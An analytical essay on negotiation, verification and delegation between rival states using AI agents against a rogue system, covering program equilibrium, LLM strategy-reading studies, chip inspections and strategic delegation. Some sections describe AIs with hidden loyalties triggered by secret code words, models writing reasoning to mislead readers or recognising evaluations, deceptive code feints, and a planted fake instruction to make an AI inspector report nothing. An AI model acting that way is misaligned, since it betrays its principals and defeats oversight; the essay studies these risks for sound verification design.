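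A procedure can be anything the two sides might do, from months of haggling to a second of messages between AIs. An imaginary mediator could produce the same result by asking each side what the trade is worth to it, working out how each would have negotiated, and announcing the outcome. Neither side would gain by lying, because the mediator already negotiates for it as well as it could itself. So if no mediator of this kind can secure every worthwhile trade, no other procedure can either.

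Suppose B wants A's records of an AI system that resembles the rogue one. The records are worth v to B, and A would lose c by handing them over. Each number is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the other, and each side knows only its own. The exchange is worthwhile whenever v is greater than c, which happens half the time. If every worthwhile exchange went ahead, the average gain would be 1/6, counting cases with no exchange as zero.

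Suppose a mediator tries to arrange all of them. If B values the records at 0.6, it gets them with probability 0.6. But B could claim a value of 0.59 and receive the terms meant for that value. In each exchange, those terms are worth 0.01 more to B than to a B whose value really is 0.59. To keep B honest, the mediator has to leave it about 0.01 × 0.6 better off than that B.

Adding up these steps from 0 to v gives v²/2, so a B with a value of 0.6 must expect to gain at least 0.18. Averaged over all possible values, this minimum is 1/6. A could exaggerate its cost, so by the same reasoning it must also gain at least 1/6 on average. Together they need 1/3, but the exchanges create only 1/6 on average, so the mediator would have to find the other 1/6 elsewhere.

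The best self-financing procedure solves this problem by giving up the least valuable exchanges. It arranges an exchange only when v exceeds c by at least 1/4. Each side then needs an average gain of only 9/128 to stay honest, and the total, 9/64, is exactly what the remaining exchanges create. The rivals keep about 84% of the possible gain of 1/6, but they miss about 44% of the worthwhile exchanges.

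Sealed offers can produce the same result without a mediator. A and B each name a price, and if B's is at least as high as A's, they exchange at the midpoint. In one equilibrium, A asks for 2c/3 + 1/4, where c is A's cost, and B offers 2v/3 + 1/12, where v is B's value. If A's cost is 0.4 and B's value is 0.6, A asks for about 0.52 and B offers about 0.48. The exchange fails even though it would have created a gain of 0.2 and neither side was hostile or made a mistake.

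Speed does not change this result. A delegate that could calculate the price in a microsecond would still ask for 0.52, because asking for 0.4 would lower its principal's expected gain. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* reports one set of results that fits this reasoning. The Bayesian agents, which estimated the other players' values, made aggressive proposals that the others often rejected, but these agents still earned more than the people or the language models.

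The theorem does not apply if everyone knows that the exchange is worthwhile. If B's value were between 1 and 2 and A's cost between 0 and 1, a fixed price of 1 would always suit both sides. A rogue system that plainly threatens both rivals could put them in this position. The theorem also does not apply to the joint-defence game, where the obstacle is doubt about what the other side will do. It therefore matters more for smaller acts of cooperation, such as sharing a particular set of records, than for deciding to resist an obvious common danger.

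Private information can still cause a war when both sides know that some settlement would be better. In Fearon's $100 example, war is worth $30 to A. Suppose B's cost of fighting is now either $10 or $30, and only B knows which. War is then worth $50 minus that cost to B, so either $40 or $20. Assume also that B accepts any offer worth at least as much to it as war.

A can offer B $40, which B will accept in either case, and keep $60. Or it can offer $20, which B will accept only if its cost of war is $30. If A thinks there is a 70% chance of that, the lower offer is worth 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 30 = $65 to A. So A makes the lower offer and takes a 30% chance of war. B can say that its cost is low, but it would say so either way. If A wants to maximise its expected payoff, a faithful AI would recommend the gamble.

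### Ways round the limit

Forethought acknowledges that, because of results like this, a side will sometimes do best by misleading the mediator. It aims to make such occasions rare, hard to recognise or not very profitable. In an online discussion of the sketches, one reader argued that a designer may as well make honesty each side's best strategy and accept the lost deals, since no other procedure does better. Others suggested ways to reduce the loss.

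One suggestion was to rely on repeated dealings, because a side that expects to negotiate again has a reputation to protect. This works best for claims that can be checked later. If A says it has 10,000 AI chips and B later counts 20,000, B will believe less of what A says next time. But B never finds out the lowest price A would have accepted for its records. Repetition can also give A a new reason to exaggerate, because if it admits today that it would share its records for little, B will offer less in future. The theorem also still applies to the series of negotiations as a whole, though the loss may be smaller.

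Negotiating over more issues together looks more promising. Suppose A and B negotiate over 100 requests for records, and everyone knows that about half of them would be burdensome for A. The mediator could let A mark only 50 as burdensome. A could still lie about which ones, but it would have little reason to, because every easy request it marked would leave a burdensome one unmarked. AI delegates would make it practical to negotiate over so many requests at once.

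But such a limit works well only if the costs are unrelated and the mediator knows roughly how many are high. Rivals' secrets often don't meet these conditions. If A's systems share one serious weakness, all 100 sets of records might reveal it, and a limit of 50 would force A to misdescribe half of them. A might refuse to take part. Bringing in more parties can also help, since competition limits how much anyone can exaggerate, but two superpowers may find nobody else who can supply what they need.

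Another reply was that the theorem assumes perfectly rational players, and real ones are not. If the best lie is too hard to calculate, people may settle for telling the truth. Its proposer conceded that this might not work, and it looks weaker for capable AIs than for people. The best price to ask was easy to work out in the example above, and the contest entrants found a way to extract secrets that would rarely work on a person. For this to work, a mediator would have to stay too complicated for the delegates to understand, and the principals would then have trouble understanding it too.

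Some people also claim that the losses are small in practice. One reader doubted that a paper cited for this claim applied much to real bargaining, because it allowed each side only a few possible values. The claim may be right for ordinary trade, where losing 16% of the gains is a nuisance, but a failed negotiation between rivals can do them far more harm than a missed trade.

Direct verification would remove the problem. If a trusted inspector could confirm what A would lose by sharing the records and what B would gain, neither could exaggerate, and every worthwhile exchange could go ahead. Some of this is a matter of fact, such as whether the records expose a weakness in A's defences. But part of A's loss depends on how much its leaders mind the exposure, which an inspector can't learn by examining a machine.

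A would also want B's value checked at the same time. If B learned that A's cost was 0.4 and kept its own value secret, it could offer just over 0.4 and take almost the whole gain.

Even mutual verification would sometimes leave A worse off. If an inspector checked both sides and they split every gain equally, A would gain about 0.083 on average, compared with 0.070 under the best procedure without verification. But if A already knows that its cost is 0, it can expect 0.28 by keeping this private and only 0.25 by having it verified. Rivals might therefore agree to verification more easily before either knows what a particular disclosure would cost it. After that, a side that would gain from secrecy would want to refuse, and its refusal would suggest to the other side that its cost was low.

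## Checking the rival and its AI

If A could inspect B, it would have less to guess about, but it may need to check three things. The first is what B has done, such as whether it has cut off the rogue system's computing power as agreed. The second is what B's AI will do in a future situation, such as the last hours of the fight, when B could gain by turning on A. The third is whether B's AI really works for B's government or for somebody who has secretly gained control of it.

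Evidence about one of these may be of little use in judging the others. A cannot predict how an AI that B installed last week will behave from even a perfect record of B's conduct last year. An AI can also behave predictably while serving the wrong people.

### Programs that read each other

Checking is easiest if each side lets a short computer program make its decision and shows that program to the other side. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) starts from John von Neumann's idea that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. In the model, each player submits a program that can read the others before choosing an action. The programs form a program equilibrium if no player could do better by submitting a different one while the others kept theirs.

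Tennenholtz's program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. The k = 1/2 version of the joint-defence game is a prisoner's dilemma in which each side gets 2 if both join, 1 if both abstain, 3 if only its rival joins and −1.5 if it joins alone. If A and B both submit Tennenholtz's program in this game, both join and each gets 2.

1. A's program compares its own text with the text of B's program. They match, so A joins.
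2. B's program makes the same comparison and B joins. Each side gets 2.
3. Now suppose B submits a program that always abstains, hoping to get 3. A's program finds that the texts differ, so A abstains.
4. B gets 1 instead of 2. If B's new program joined, B would get −1.5. No other program does better for B, and the same is true for A.

B cannot change its own choice without also changing A's, so cheating no longer pays.

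Tennenholtz also proves, more generally, that programs like this can support any outcome the players could bring about, as long as each player gets at least the payoff the others could hold it to by punishing it. In the example, that minimum is 1. Some of these outcomes are very lopsided. If A always joins and B joins with probability 5/7, A expects 1, no better than if both abstained, and B expects about 2.3. Two programs that always abstain are also an equilibrium. Readable programs can therefore enforce a bargain, but A and B still have to agree on one.

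The comparison is also very fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that adding a comment to one copy's code would make the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the code does. Rival states would probably never run identical negotiators anyway, because each AI has to pursue its own side's aims.

### Cooperation by proof

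*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a more flexible program called FairBot. FairBot cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise it defects. As long as its logic proves only true statements, no program can exploit FairBot, because it never cooperates with a program that will defect.

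The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so it seems they could equally well both cooperate or both defect. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb settles the question. If a logical system capable of basic arithmetic can prove the statement "if X has a proof, then X is true", it can also prove X. Let X be the claim that both FairBots cooperate.

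1. Suppose X has a proof. Then there is a proof that A's FairBot cooperates and a proof that B's does.
2. Each FairBot would find the proof about the other and cooperate, so X would be true.
3. These steps rely only on how the two programs work, so the logical system can follow them too. It can therefore prove that if X has a proof, X is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove X. Both FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

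The argument doesn't work for defection, because a FairBot defects when its search fails, not when it proves that the other will defect.

Two FairBots can cooperate even if different people wrote them in different programming languages. They can also do so in limited time, searching only for proofs up to a certain length, if that length is large enough. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) checked this with proof-verification software in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents the result to mathematicians as an example of how logic can apply to cooperation between AIs.

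FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate with everyone. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a waste, because FairBot could have defected without being punished. So they designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against unconditional cooperators. A ruthless principal would want a delegate like this, so its rival would be unwise to send one that always joins. But in the joint-defence game with k = 0, even a ruthless principal would join an unconditional joiner, because it gets 4 by joining and only 3 by abstaining.

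A program could also predict its rival by running a copy of it. But if the rival does the same, the simulations never end and neither program reaches a decision. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, studies programs that work by simulation and considers them relatively robust, because they respond the same way to any two opponents that behave alike.

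### Seeing only part of the rival's program

Real rivals would show each other much less than their full code. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program only probabilities for which program it faces. A program cooperates if the other is likely enough to be one it would choose to cooperate with. They tested eight programs in a prisoner's dilemma, varying the probability required for cooperation and how much of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity they removed.

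In one version, programs required a probability of 0.8. When the researchers removed 47% of the uncertainty, every equilibrium led to mutual defection, but at 48% a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared. They also simulated populations in which successful programs became more common, and at 48% every population ended up cooperating. The threshold for cooperation fell to 14% when programs required a probability of only 0.5, and rose to full transparency when they required certainty.

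These figures come from eight simple programs and one set of payoffs, and they depend on an assumption about an unsolved problem in logic. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but there is no longer a single threshold. The connection between caution and transparency probably holds more generally. This is a problem for rivals, because a government that needs to see a lot before it cooperates may also be the least willing to show anything.

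Suppose both sides could replace their programs with ones that behave differently but look the same to the other side. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player picks one program without randomising, the possible equilibrium outcomes are exactly those of the original game. In a prisoner's dilemma, both therefore defect. But in the joint-defence game, joining together is already an equilibrium when k is below 1/4. Rivals who care more than that about relative gains need a check that would detect the replacement.

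Tests that only ask an AI questions may not detect cheating, because B's AI could give A reassuring answers and still act differently in situations A didn't test. Such testing deters cheating only if the AI can't distinguish a test from the real situation. Duclaux and colleagues connect this to the worry that current AI models may recognise evaluations.

### Language models as readers of strategy

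Until recently, programs were bad at analysing each other's code. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), the most successful entrants in a 2013 prisoner's dilemma tournament ignored their opponents' code because analysing it was unreliable. Language models can read code without proving anything about it, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using them as approximate interpreters of an opponent's program.

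Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well models can predict a strategy's behavior from its code. They showed models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the names of the strategies, and 84% when they scrambled nearly every name in the code. Models were less accurate on strategies that used randomness.

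This is impressive, but the people who wrote the programs were not trying to deceive a language model. A government trying to hide a betrayal would design its code to pass inspection, and might use its own AI to test whether the code would fool a reader.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents built on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. After each of ten rounds, the agents could read their opponent's last program and write a new one. Some were told only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. The programs reflected these instructions, and only the agents told to deceive made much use of feints, code that seemed designed mainly to mislead its reader. A faithful AI's code would presumably reflect its principal's intentions in the same way.

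The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents, which is encouraging. But when the researchers simulated which types of agent would spread, both cooperative and deceptive populations were stable in the prisoner's dilemma. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, the agents that simply maximised their payoff took over. Making code readable therefore didn't ensure that honest agents would win.

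*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* goes further by having players write their strategies in ordinary prose, which a language model interprets. This is closer to how a government would brief a negotiator. But prose is ambiguous, and a model's reading of it lacks the certainty of FairBot's proof. If A's strategy is to join when B "shows good faith", B would want to know how A's AI interprets that phrase.

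An AI might also cooperate because it thinks its opponent reasons as it does. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) showed nine models a score for how similar they were to the other player in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Six always defected at a score of 0%, became fully cooperative somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never at higher scores. Each of these results comes from only ten answers.

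Rivals should be careful with this kind of cooperation. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to the scores even when these were random noise. Models that compared their own reasoning with another model's also tended to judge the two very similar. A rival could therefore win cooperation by making its AI merely look similar. Two governments might also give the same model opposite aims, and its usual behaviour would then be poor evidence of what it would do for either.

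### What weights and reasoning reveal

FairBot's behaviour follows from a few lines of code that anyone can read. A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. Even if B gave A a complete copy of these numbers, A would find no plain statement in them of an intention to honour an agreement. Duclaux and colleagues say that much work remains to connect their simple programs to large neural networks. They expect interpretability research, which studies what happens inside such networks, to help.

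The weights only partly determine how an AI behaves. Kundu and colleagues point out that two AI agents are exact copies only if they share the same base model, instructions and surrounding software. To predict what B's AI will do, A would therefore need to see B's instructions, which might include the worst terms B would accept. If B revealed its instructions to prove that its AI is honest, it could lose much of its bargaining power.

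Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and reading it seems to be an easier way to check them. "Monitorability" is how well an observer can detect a model's behaviour from evidence such as this reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that this model's reasoning has become less monitorable. This matters to B's rival too, which would normally have much less access to B's AI than the developer does. Even better access to the reasoning might not be enough, since an AI that knows the rival is reading could write it to influence what the rival believes.

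### Hidden loyalties

An AI has a hidden loyalty if it secretly serves somebody other than its stated principal. The developer might have trained it to favour the company, or an official might have arranged for it to obey him instead of the government. A foreign intelligence service might have tampered with its training data. In each case the AI could serve its stated principal faithfully for years, until a particular situation arose.

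A hidden loyalty in B's AI would undermine an agreement even if B's leaders were sincere. A could verify everything those leaders say and still be wrong about what their AI will do. B's leaders can't settle the matter by vouching for their AI, because they may not know about the loyalty either. In a joint defence, A would also have to consider whether the rogue system had influenced B's AI, since any access A gave B's AI might then help the rogue system.

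Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a hidden loyalty that rarely affects the AI's behaviour. Suppose it does so in one situation in a million. If A tests 10,000 random situations, the chance that they include one of these is only about 1%. A saboteur could make the loyalty even harder to find by choosing a trigger that A could not reproduce, such as a secret code word.

A might learn more from how B built the AI. It could ask who had access to the training data, who could change the weights, and whether anyone outside the government can still send the AI instructions. People who worked on the system may know the answers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers interviews and whistleblower programmes likely to be effective for checking many kinds of claim. But B might refuse to let A interview its engineers even if it is sincere,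 because the engineers also know other secrets.

### How good a test has to be

A test does not need to be perfect to make cooperation possible. Suppose A thinks there is a 1/2 chance that B is sincere and will join the common defence. An insincere B will abstain. A has a test that 90% of sincere rivals pass, and f is the proportion of insincere rivals that also pass. If B passes, the probability that it is sincere is

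(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × f) = 0.9 / (0.9 + f).

In the original joint-defence game, this has to be at least 2/3, so f can be at most 0.45. A test would therefore be enough even if nearly half of all cheats passed it. The requirement becomes much stricter if the rivals care about relative gains.

| Value of k | Trust threshold | Most insincere rivals that can pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 45% |
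| 0.1 | 0.78 | 26% |
| 0.2 | 0.92 | 8% |
| 1/4 | 1 | None |

A more suspicious A also needs a better test. If A initially believes there is only a 1/5 chance that B is sincere, then even at k = 0 the test must let no more than about 11% of insincere rivals pass.

Several weak tests can sometimes replace a strong one. If 60% of insincere rivals pass a test, passing it raises the probability of sincerity from 0.5 to only 0.6. Passing two such tests raises it to 0.69, which is above the threshold. But this assumes that an insincere rival's chance of passing the second test doesn't depend on having passed the first. If the same trick works on both tests, the second adds little evidence.

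The value of f also depends on how well B can prepare. A test that catches most cheating the first time may catch very little once B knows the questions. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, recommends keeping the content of tests secret while making the infrastructure that runs them transparent. Each side could then check that the testing equipment was safe without learning the questions in advance.

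The rivals also need to know each other's results. Suppose both are sincere and run the test with f = 0.45. A passes, so B thinks there is a 2/3 chance that A is sincere. But a sincere A will join only if B has also passed, and if A keeps B's result secret, B can be only 90% confident that it passed. B puts the probability of A joining at 2/3 × 0.9 = 0.6, and abstains. If they announced the results, both would be just willing to join.

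### Inspections between states

Most proposals for inspecting a rival's AI deal with its conduct. Harack and colleagues assess which AI agreements states could verify now and which they could verify after five years of serious effort. Some of their examples are close to what a pact against a rogue system would need.

| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
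| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

A and B could thus share warnings and fund a common defence now. They would have more trouble checking the part of the pact they would probably need most, which is that each searches its own data centres for the rogue system and shuts down any copies it finds.

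Harack and colleagues deliberately make pessimistic assumptions. For example, they assume that states can train large models across many small data centres, and that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work. Verification might be easier if these assumptions are wrong.

Harack's group, like Scher and Thiergart, concentrates on the specialised chips that run AI, because physical objects are easier to control than data or algorithms. Inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately, count the chips, and install cameras to make sure nobody removes them. Later, the chips' replies to servers in known locations could show roughly where the chips are. A signal can't travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within two thousandths of a second must be within 300 kilometres of the server. But each chip would need a secret key to identify itself, and somebody who extracted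 the key could make another machine reply in the chip's place.

Checking what the chips are doing is harder. Scher and Thiergart suggest accounting for chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in 30 days. If inspectors can verify how it used 7 million of them, the missing 200,000 are far too few for a forbidden training run that needs 5 million. But if the rival has 50 such data centres, each missing 200,000 chip-hours, the total is 10 million, and the rival could have split the forbidden run between them.

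Inspectors could verify the declared work by repeating a sample of it in a data centre that both sides trust. They could also limit how much data flows between groups of chips, so that the groups could answer users' questions but not efficiently train a large model together. Scher and Thiergart conclude that most of the methods they survey still need years of research, but that greater physical access can often make up for missing technology.

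A state may need to show its rival a great deal to prove that it is keeping an agreement, and the more access it gives, the more the rival can learn that could help it attack. This risk can be enough to prevent cooperation. Suppose an inspection raises A's confidence that B will join from 0.5 to 0.75, above A's threshold of 2/3 for joining. But B's inspectors have also learned about A's weaknesses, which lowers A's payoff from joining alone from 0 to −2. The threshold rises to 4/5, so A still abstains.

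States have sometimes reduced this conflict. According to Harack and colleagues, new ways of verifying missiles towards the end of the Cold War helped make agreements such as the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 possible. For AI, they propose installing special-purpose verification equipment in data centres and building a shared data centre that both sides have checked. The shared data centre would examine confidential information without revealing it to either side. They think this could work within a few years if states made a serious effort.

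### Inspectors that forget

An AI inspector could run on a sealed computer at B's site, answer a question both sides had agreed on, and then have its memory and all the data it had read deleted, whereas a human inspector can't be made to forget a military secret. A might learn that B's AI had no instructions to attack A without learning what its instructions were. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI both sides trust could make such checks possible, but they say this depends on favourable developments in AI.

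Deletion doesn't stop secrets from leaking through the answers. Twenty yes-or-no questions can distinguish about a million possibilities, so the two sides would have to limit the number of questions as well as their content. They would also have to make sure the inspector had no other way to send information out.

B could try to deceive the inspector by hiding a fake technical instruction in its records, telling the inspector to report that it had found nothing. Inject+Voss used a similar fake instruction in the MIT negotiation contest. A would want to test the inspector against such tricks beforehand, but B would want to know that A could not use the tests to teach the inspector a trick of A's own.

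Both sides would also have to rule out hidden loyalties in the inspector. This may be easier than ruling them out in each other's negotiators, because the inspector has a narrower job and needs no secret instructions from either side. Both sides could examine the same copy and watch it being installed. But if they can't tell from its weights whom it serves, their trust in it will still depend largely on whether they trust the people who built it.

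### The pledges and talks of September 2026

The most prominent recent steps towards checking AI developers rely on people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and Anthropic committed to allowing this. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment.

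An evaluator inside a company can see things that outside tests miss, such as how the company trained a model and whether its staff are worried about it. This could help two competing companies trust each other, if each accepts the other's evaluators as independent. It would help two rival states less. The Chinese government would have little reason to rely on an American evaluator's report about an American company, and the pledges do not give Chinese inspectors access.

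The United States and China have begun to talk directly about AI. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) covers the agreement that followed a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. On 25 September the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. In an emergency, a government that had lost control of an AI could use the channel to tell the other that it wasn't launching an attack. But the other government would still have to decide whether to believe the warning, since a government that was attacking would have good reason to send the same message.

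## Delegates whose aims differ from their principals'

A can inspect B's delegate to learn what it is likely to do, but this doesn't change what B wants. If B minds A's gains enough, even a perfect inspection of B's faithful delegate will only confirm that it will abstain. B might do better with a delegate whose aims differ from its own. Economists call it strategic delegation when someone appoints such a delegate to change how others respond.

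### Why a principal might want an unfaithful delegate

*Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* traces the underlying idea to the economist Thomas Schelling, whose work of 1956 and 1960 showed that players can do better by committing themselves in advance. One way is to hand the game to an agent with irreversible instructions.

Later economists changed the agent's incentives instead of giving it fixed orders. Leskelä (2020), in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, describes a 1985 model by John Vickers in which each principal first appoints a delegate, and the delegates then play the main game according to their own incentives. She also cites a 1987 paper by Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd for the case of a manager responsible only for keeping a company in its market. Competitors will expect this manager to respond differently to their attempts to enter than a manager responsible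 for profits would.

Suppose a company earns 10 while it has a market to itself. If a competitor enters, the company can share the market and earn 4, or start a price war and lose 1. The competitor gains 3 from sharing and loses 2 in a price war. A manager who tries to maximise profit will share, so the competitor enters and the company earns 4. A manager who would fight for the market at any cost keeps the competitor out and the company earns 10, so the owners make more money with a manager who isn't trying to maximise profit.

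A perfectly faithful delegate does not add this kind of commitment. Once the competitor has entered, the owners would rather share the market, so an AI that tries to do what they want will share it too, and the competitor can predict this. An intent-aligned AI could advise its principal to appoint a different delegate, or help build one, but the new delegate would be useful only because it would sometimes act against its principal's wishes.

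### A softer delegate in the joint-defence game

The manager in this example is tougher than the owners. Rivals who want to cooperate may need delegates that are softer than they are. Suppose A and B both have a k of 0.3, so each subtracts 0.3 times its rival's payoff from its own. The joint-defence game then looks like this to the two principals:

| | B joins | B abstains |
|---|---|---|
| A joins | 2.8, 2.8 | −0.9, 3 |
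| A abstains | 3, −0.9 | 1.4, 1.4 |

Each principal does better by abstaining whatever the other does. Faithful delegates therefore abstain, and each principal gets 1.4.

Suppose both principals publicly and irrevocably appoint delegates with a k of 0. These delegates care only about their own side's payoff, so each prefers joining a willing partner (4) to abstaining (3). If each expects the other to join, both join and the principals get 2.8 each, though the principals still dislike each other's gains as much as before.

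Appointing such a delegate is safe as long as both sides can see the appointments. If A appoints one and B keeps a faithful delegate, A's delegate knows that B's delegate will abstain, so it abstains too. A gets 1.4, the same as it would get with a faithful delegate.

The new delegates still need to trust each other, because their trust threshold is 2/3. A principal could lower this threshold by choosing a delegate that counts half of the rival's gains as a benefit. Such a delegate would join if it thought there was at least a 1/3 chance that the other would. But a delegate that valued the rival's gains at three times its own would join whatever it expected the other to do. B could then keep its faithful delegate, abstain, and get 3.

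Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991), in *Observable Contracts*, studied games in which several players delegate. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* credits this line of work with showing that delegates can support a range of outcomes in a game played only once, much as repeated play can. But the contracts in the 1991 paper are observable.

If B can secretly replace its new delegate with a faithful one, the arrangement collapses. A's delegate joins, B's abstains, and B gets 3 instead of 2.8. A can make the same swap. Since each side expects the other to do it, both delegates abstain and each side gets 1.4 again.

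The swap doesn't have to be impossible, though. Let d be the probability that A detects B's swap in time for A's delegate to abstain. If B swaps, it expects

3(1 − d) + 1.4d,

which is no more than 2.8 if d is at least 1/8. A fairly unreliable check would therefore be enough at k = 0.3. At k = 1/2, where B gets 2 from joining together and 1 from abstaining together, d has to be at least 1/2. More hostile rivals need better checks, as they also do when they test each other's sincerity.

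### Contracts nobody else can see

Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, finds that a contract between a principal and an agent can't act as a commitment, in the sense of changing the possible equilibrium outcomes, if outsiders can't observe it and two other conditions hold. Everyone must know that some contract would solve the usual problems of getting an agent to serve its principal, and the principal and agent must have the same preferences over income and effort.

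A faithful AI comes close to meeting these conditions. It needs no bonus to work hard, and it shares its principal's aims. The principal's rival can therefore assume that any secret instructions are to do what is best for the principal at the time. On this reading, better alignment would make secret delegation less useful as a commitment.

Katz thinks his conditions typically fail for human agents. A contract may then commit the agent through terms that the principal included for other reasons. For example, a government might have to protect its ambassadors from blame for failed talks, because otherwise nobody would take the job. Its rivals could guess this without seeing the contract, and would expect the ambassadors to hold out longer.

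Something similar might happen with AI if principals need delegates that report back honestly, and developers can't easily train an AI to be honest only with its principal. A rival could then rely on some of that honesty without seeing the AI's instructions. But this would depend on a limit in how precisely developers can shape an AI, which they might overcome.

### Cooperative lawyers

People suing each other have a similar problem, and lawyers sometimes solve it. Gilson and Mnookin (1994), in *Disputing Through Agents*, imagine two people asking a judge to divide $100 between them. Each has information that would hurt their own case. If both disclose everything, each gets $50. If both hide what they can, each has to spend $15 to uncover part of what the other hid, and ends up with $35. If only one hides information, that person gets $70 and the other $15. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so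 both hide what they can.

A contract to "disclose all material information" might not help, because it is hard to enforce. Each side may know that the other is being obstructive but be unable to prove it to a judge, who knows less about the case than either side does.

In Gilson and Mnookin's solution, each person hires a lawyer before the dispute begins, and some lawyers are known to cooperate. The clients then reveal their choices. A client who chose a cooperative lawyer can switch to an aggressive one without penalty if the other client did not also choose a cooperative one. After that, nobody can change lawyers. Starting with a cooperative lawyer is therefore never worse than starting with an aggressive one, and if both clients do it, each gets $50.

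The lawyer's reputation acts as a bond. Cooperative lawyers can charge more, and they would lose that extra income if other lawyers found out they had cheated. The opposing lawyer only has to recognise the cheating and tell colleagues, which is easier than proving it in court. But the bond fails if a client can offer the lawyer more than the reputation is worth.

Croson and Mnookin (1997), in *Does Disputing Through Agents Enhance Cooperation?*, tested the idea with 86 students at Harvard Law School. Each student chose an agent to play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. One agent always cooperated, another always defected, and a third played whatever mixture the student specified. When students could see the other side's choice and switch, 76.1% chose the cooperative agent, compared with 17.5% when they could not.

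Nine students in the second group chose the cooperative agent but found that their counterpart had not, and all nine switched. That left 13 of the 23 pairs with two cooperative agents, so mutual cooperation was less common than the initial choices suggest. The experiment also took the agents' reputations as given. Its "lawyers" were fixed rules that could not be bribed or persuaded, so they resemble simple AI delegates more than real lawyers.

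Evidence that real lawyers play this part is weaker. Mnookin discussed the subject with 20 family lawyers in California, and he and an assistant interviewed five more closely. The lawyers readily agreed on which colleagues were cooperative. Those with cooperative reputations said they exchanged documents informally and turned away clients who wanted a fight. Gilson and Mnookin call these findings only suggestive. They also heard that divorce practice was more adversarial in New York and Los Angeles than in San Francisco, perhaps because lawyers in a larger community meet the same opponents less often.

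Hiring a lawyer may also be part of the problem. In *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl (2013) ask whether each party hires a lawyer hoping to exploit the other and knowing it could be exploited without one. Gilson and Mnookin discuss an earlier version of the paper, which found roughly this pattern in New Jersey arbitration involving public safety workers. They reply that if both sides had to disclose early whether they were hiring lawyers, neither would have to hire one out of fear.

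Even cooperative lawyers can't help clients who have nothing to gain from cooperating. In New York in the 1970s, a defendant who lost a case owed at most 6% interest for the period before judgment, while market rates rose far above that. A defendant who owed money could therefore profit from delay, however much both sides spent on fighting. The equivalent in the joint-defence game is a k above 1, at which the rivals prefer abstaining together to joining together, so no principal would want a softer delegate.

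### An AI developer's reputation

An AI developer could offer delegates with a reputation for cooperation, much as a large law firm does. The firm's lawyers share its reputation, so a single betrayal could cost it business everywhere. A large firm is also less vulnerable to pressure from any one client. Gilson and Mnookin contrast an audit firm that missed a massive fraud, and had earned over 40% of its revenue from the client responsible, with a much larger firm whose biggest client paid only 0.5% of its revenue. There are also few leading AI developers, so customers could learn their reputations fairly quickly.

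But an AI is easier to replace than a lawyer. Changing lawyers in the middle of a case is expensive because the new one has to learn the facts, which discourages clients from switching. A new AI could read the whole file in minutes. If the principal could retrain or reinstruct its current AI, it might not need a new one.

A government can also put more pressure on a developer than a client can put on a law firm. It might order a company in its own country to alter a delegate and keep the change secret. The US and China would each have reason to doubt a promise from the other's developers to refuse such an order. Reputation therefore seems more promising for two companies that use an independent developer's AI than for two hostile states.

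Leskelä points out that if the stakes grow over time, even an agent that intends to cheat later has reason to be honest while they are low. A good record in small disputes is then weak evidence of how the agent will behave in a large one, and even weaker when one side could eliminate the other and never face a later round. A developer might have an excellent record with trade contracts and still give in when its government's survival was at stake.

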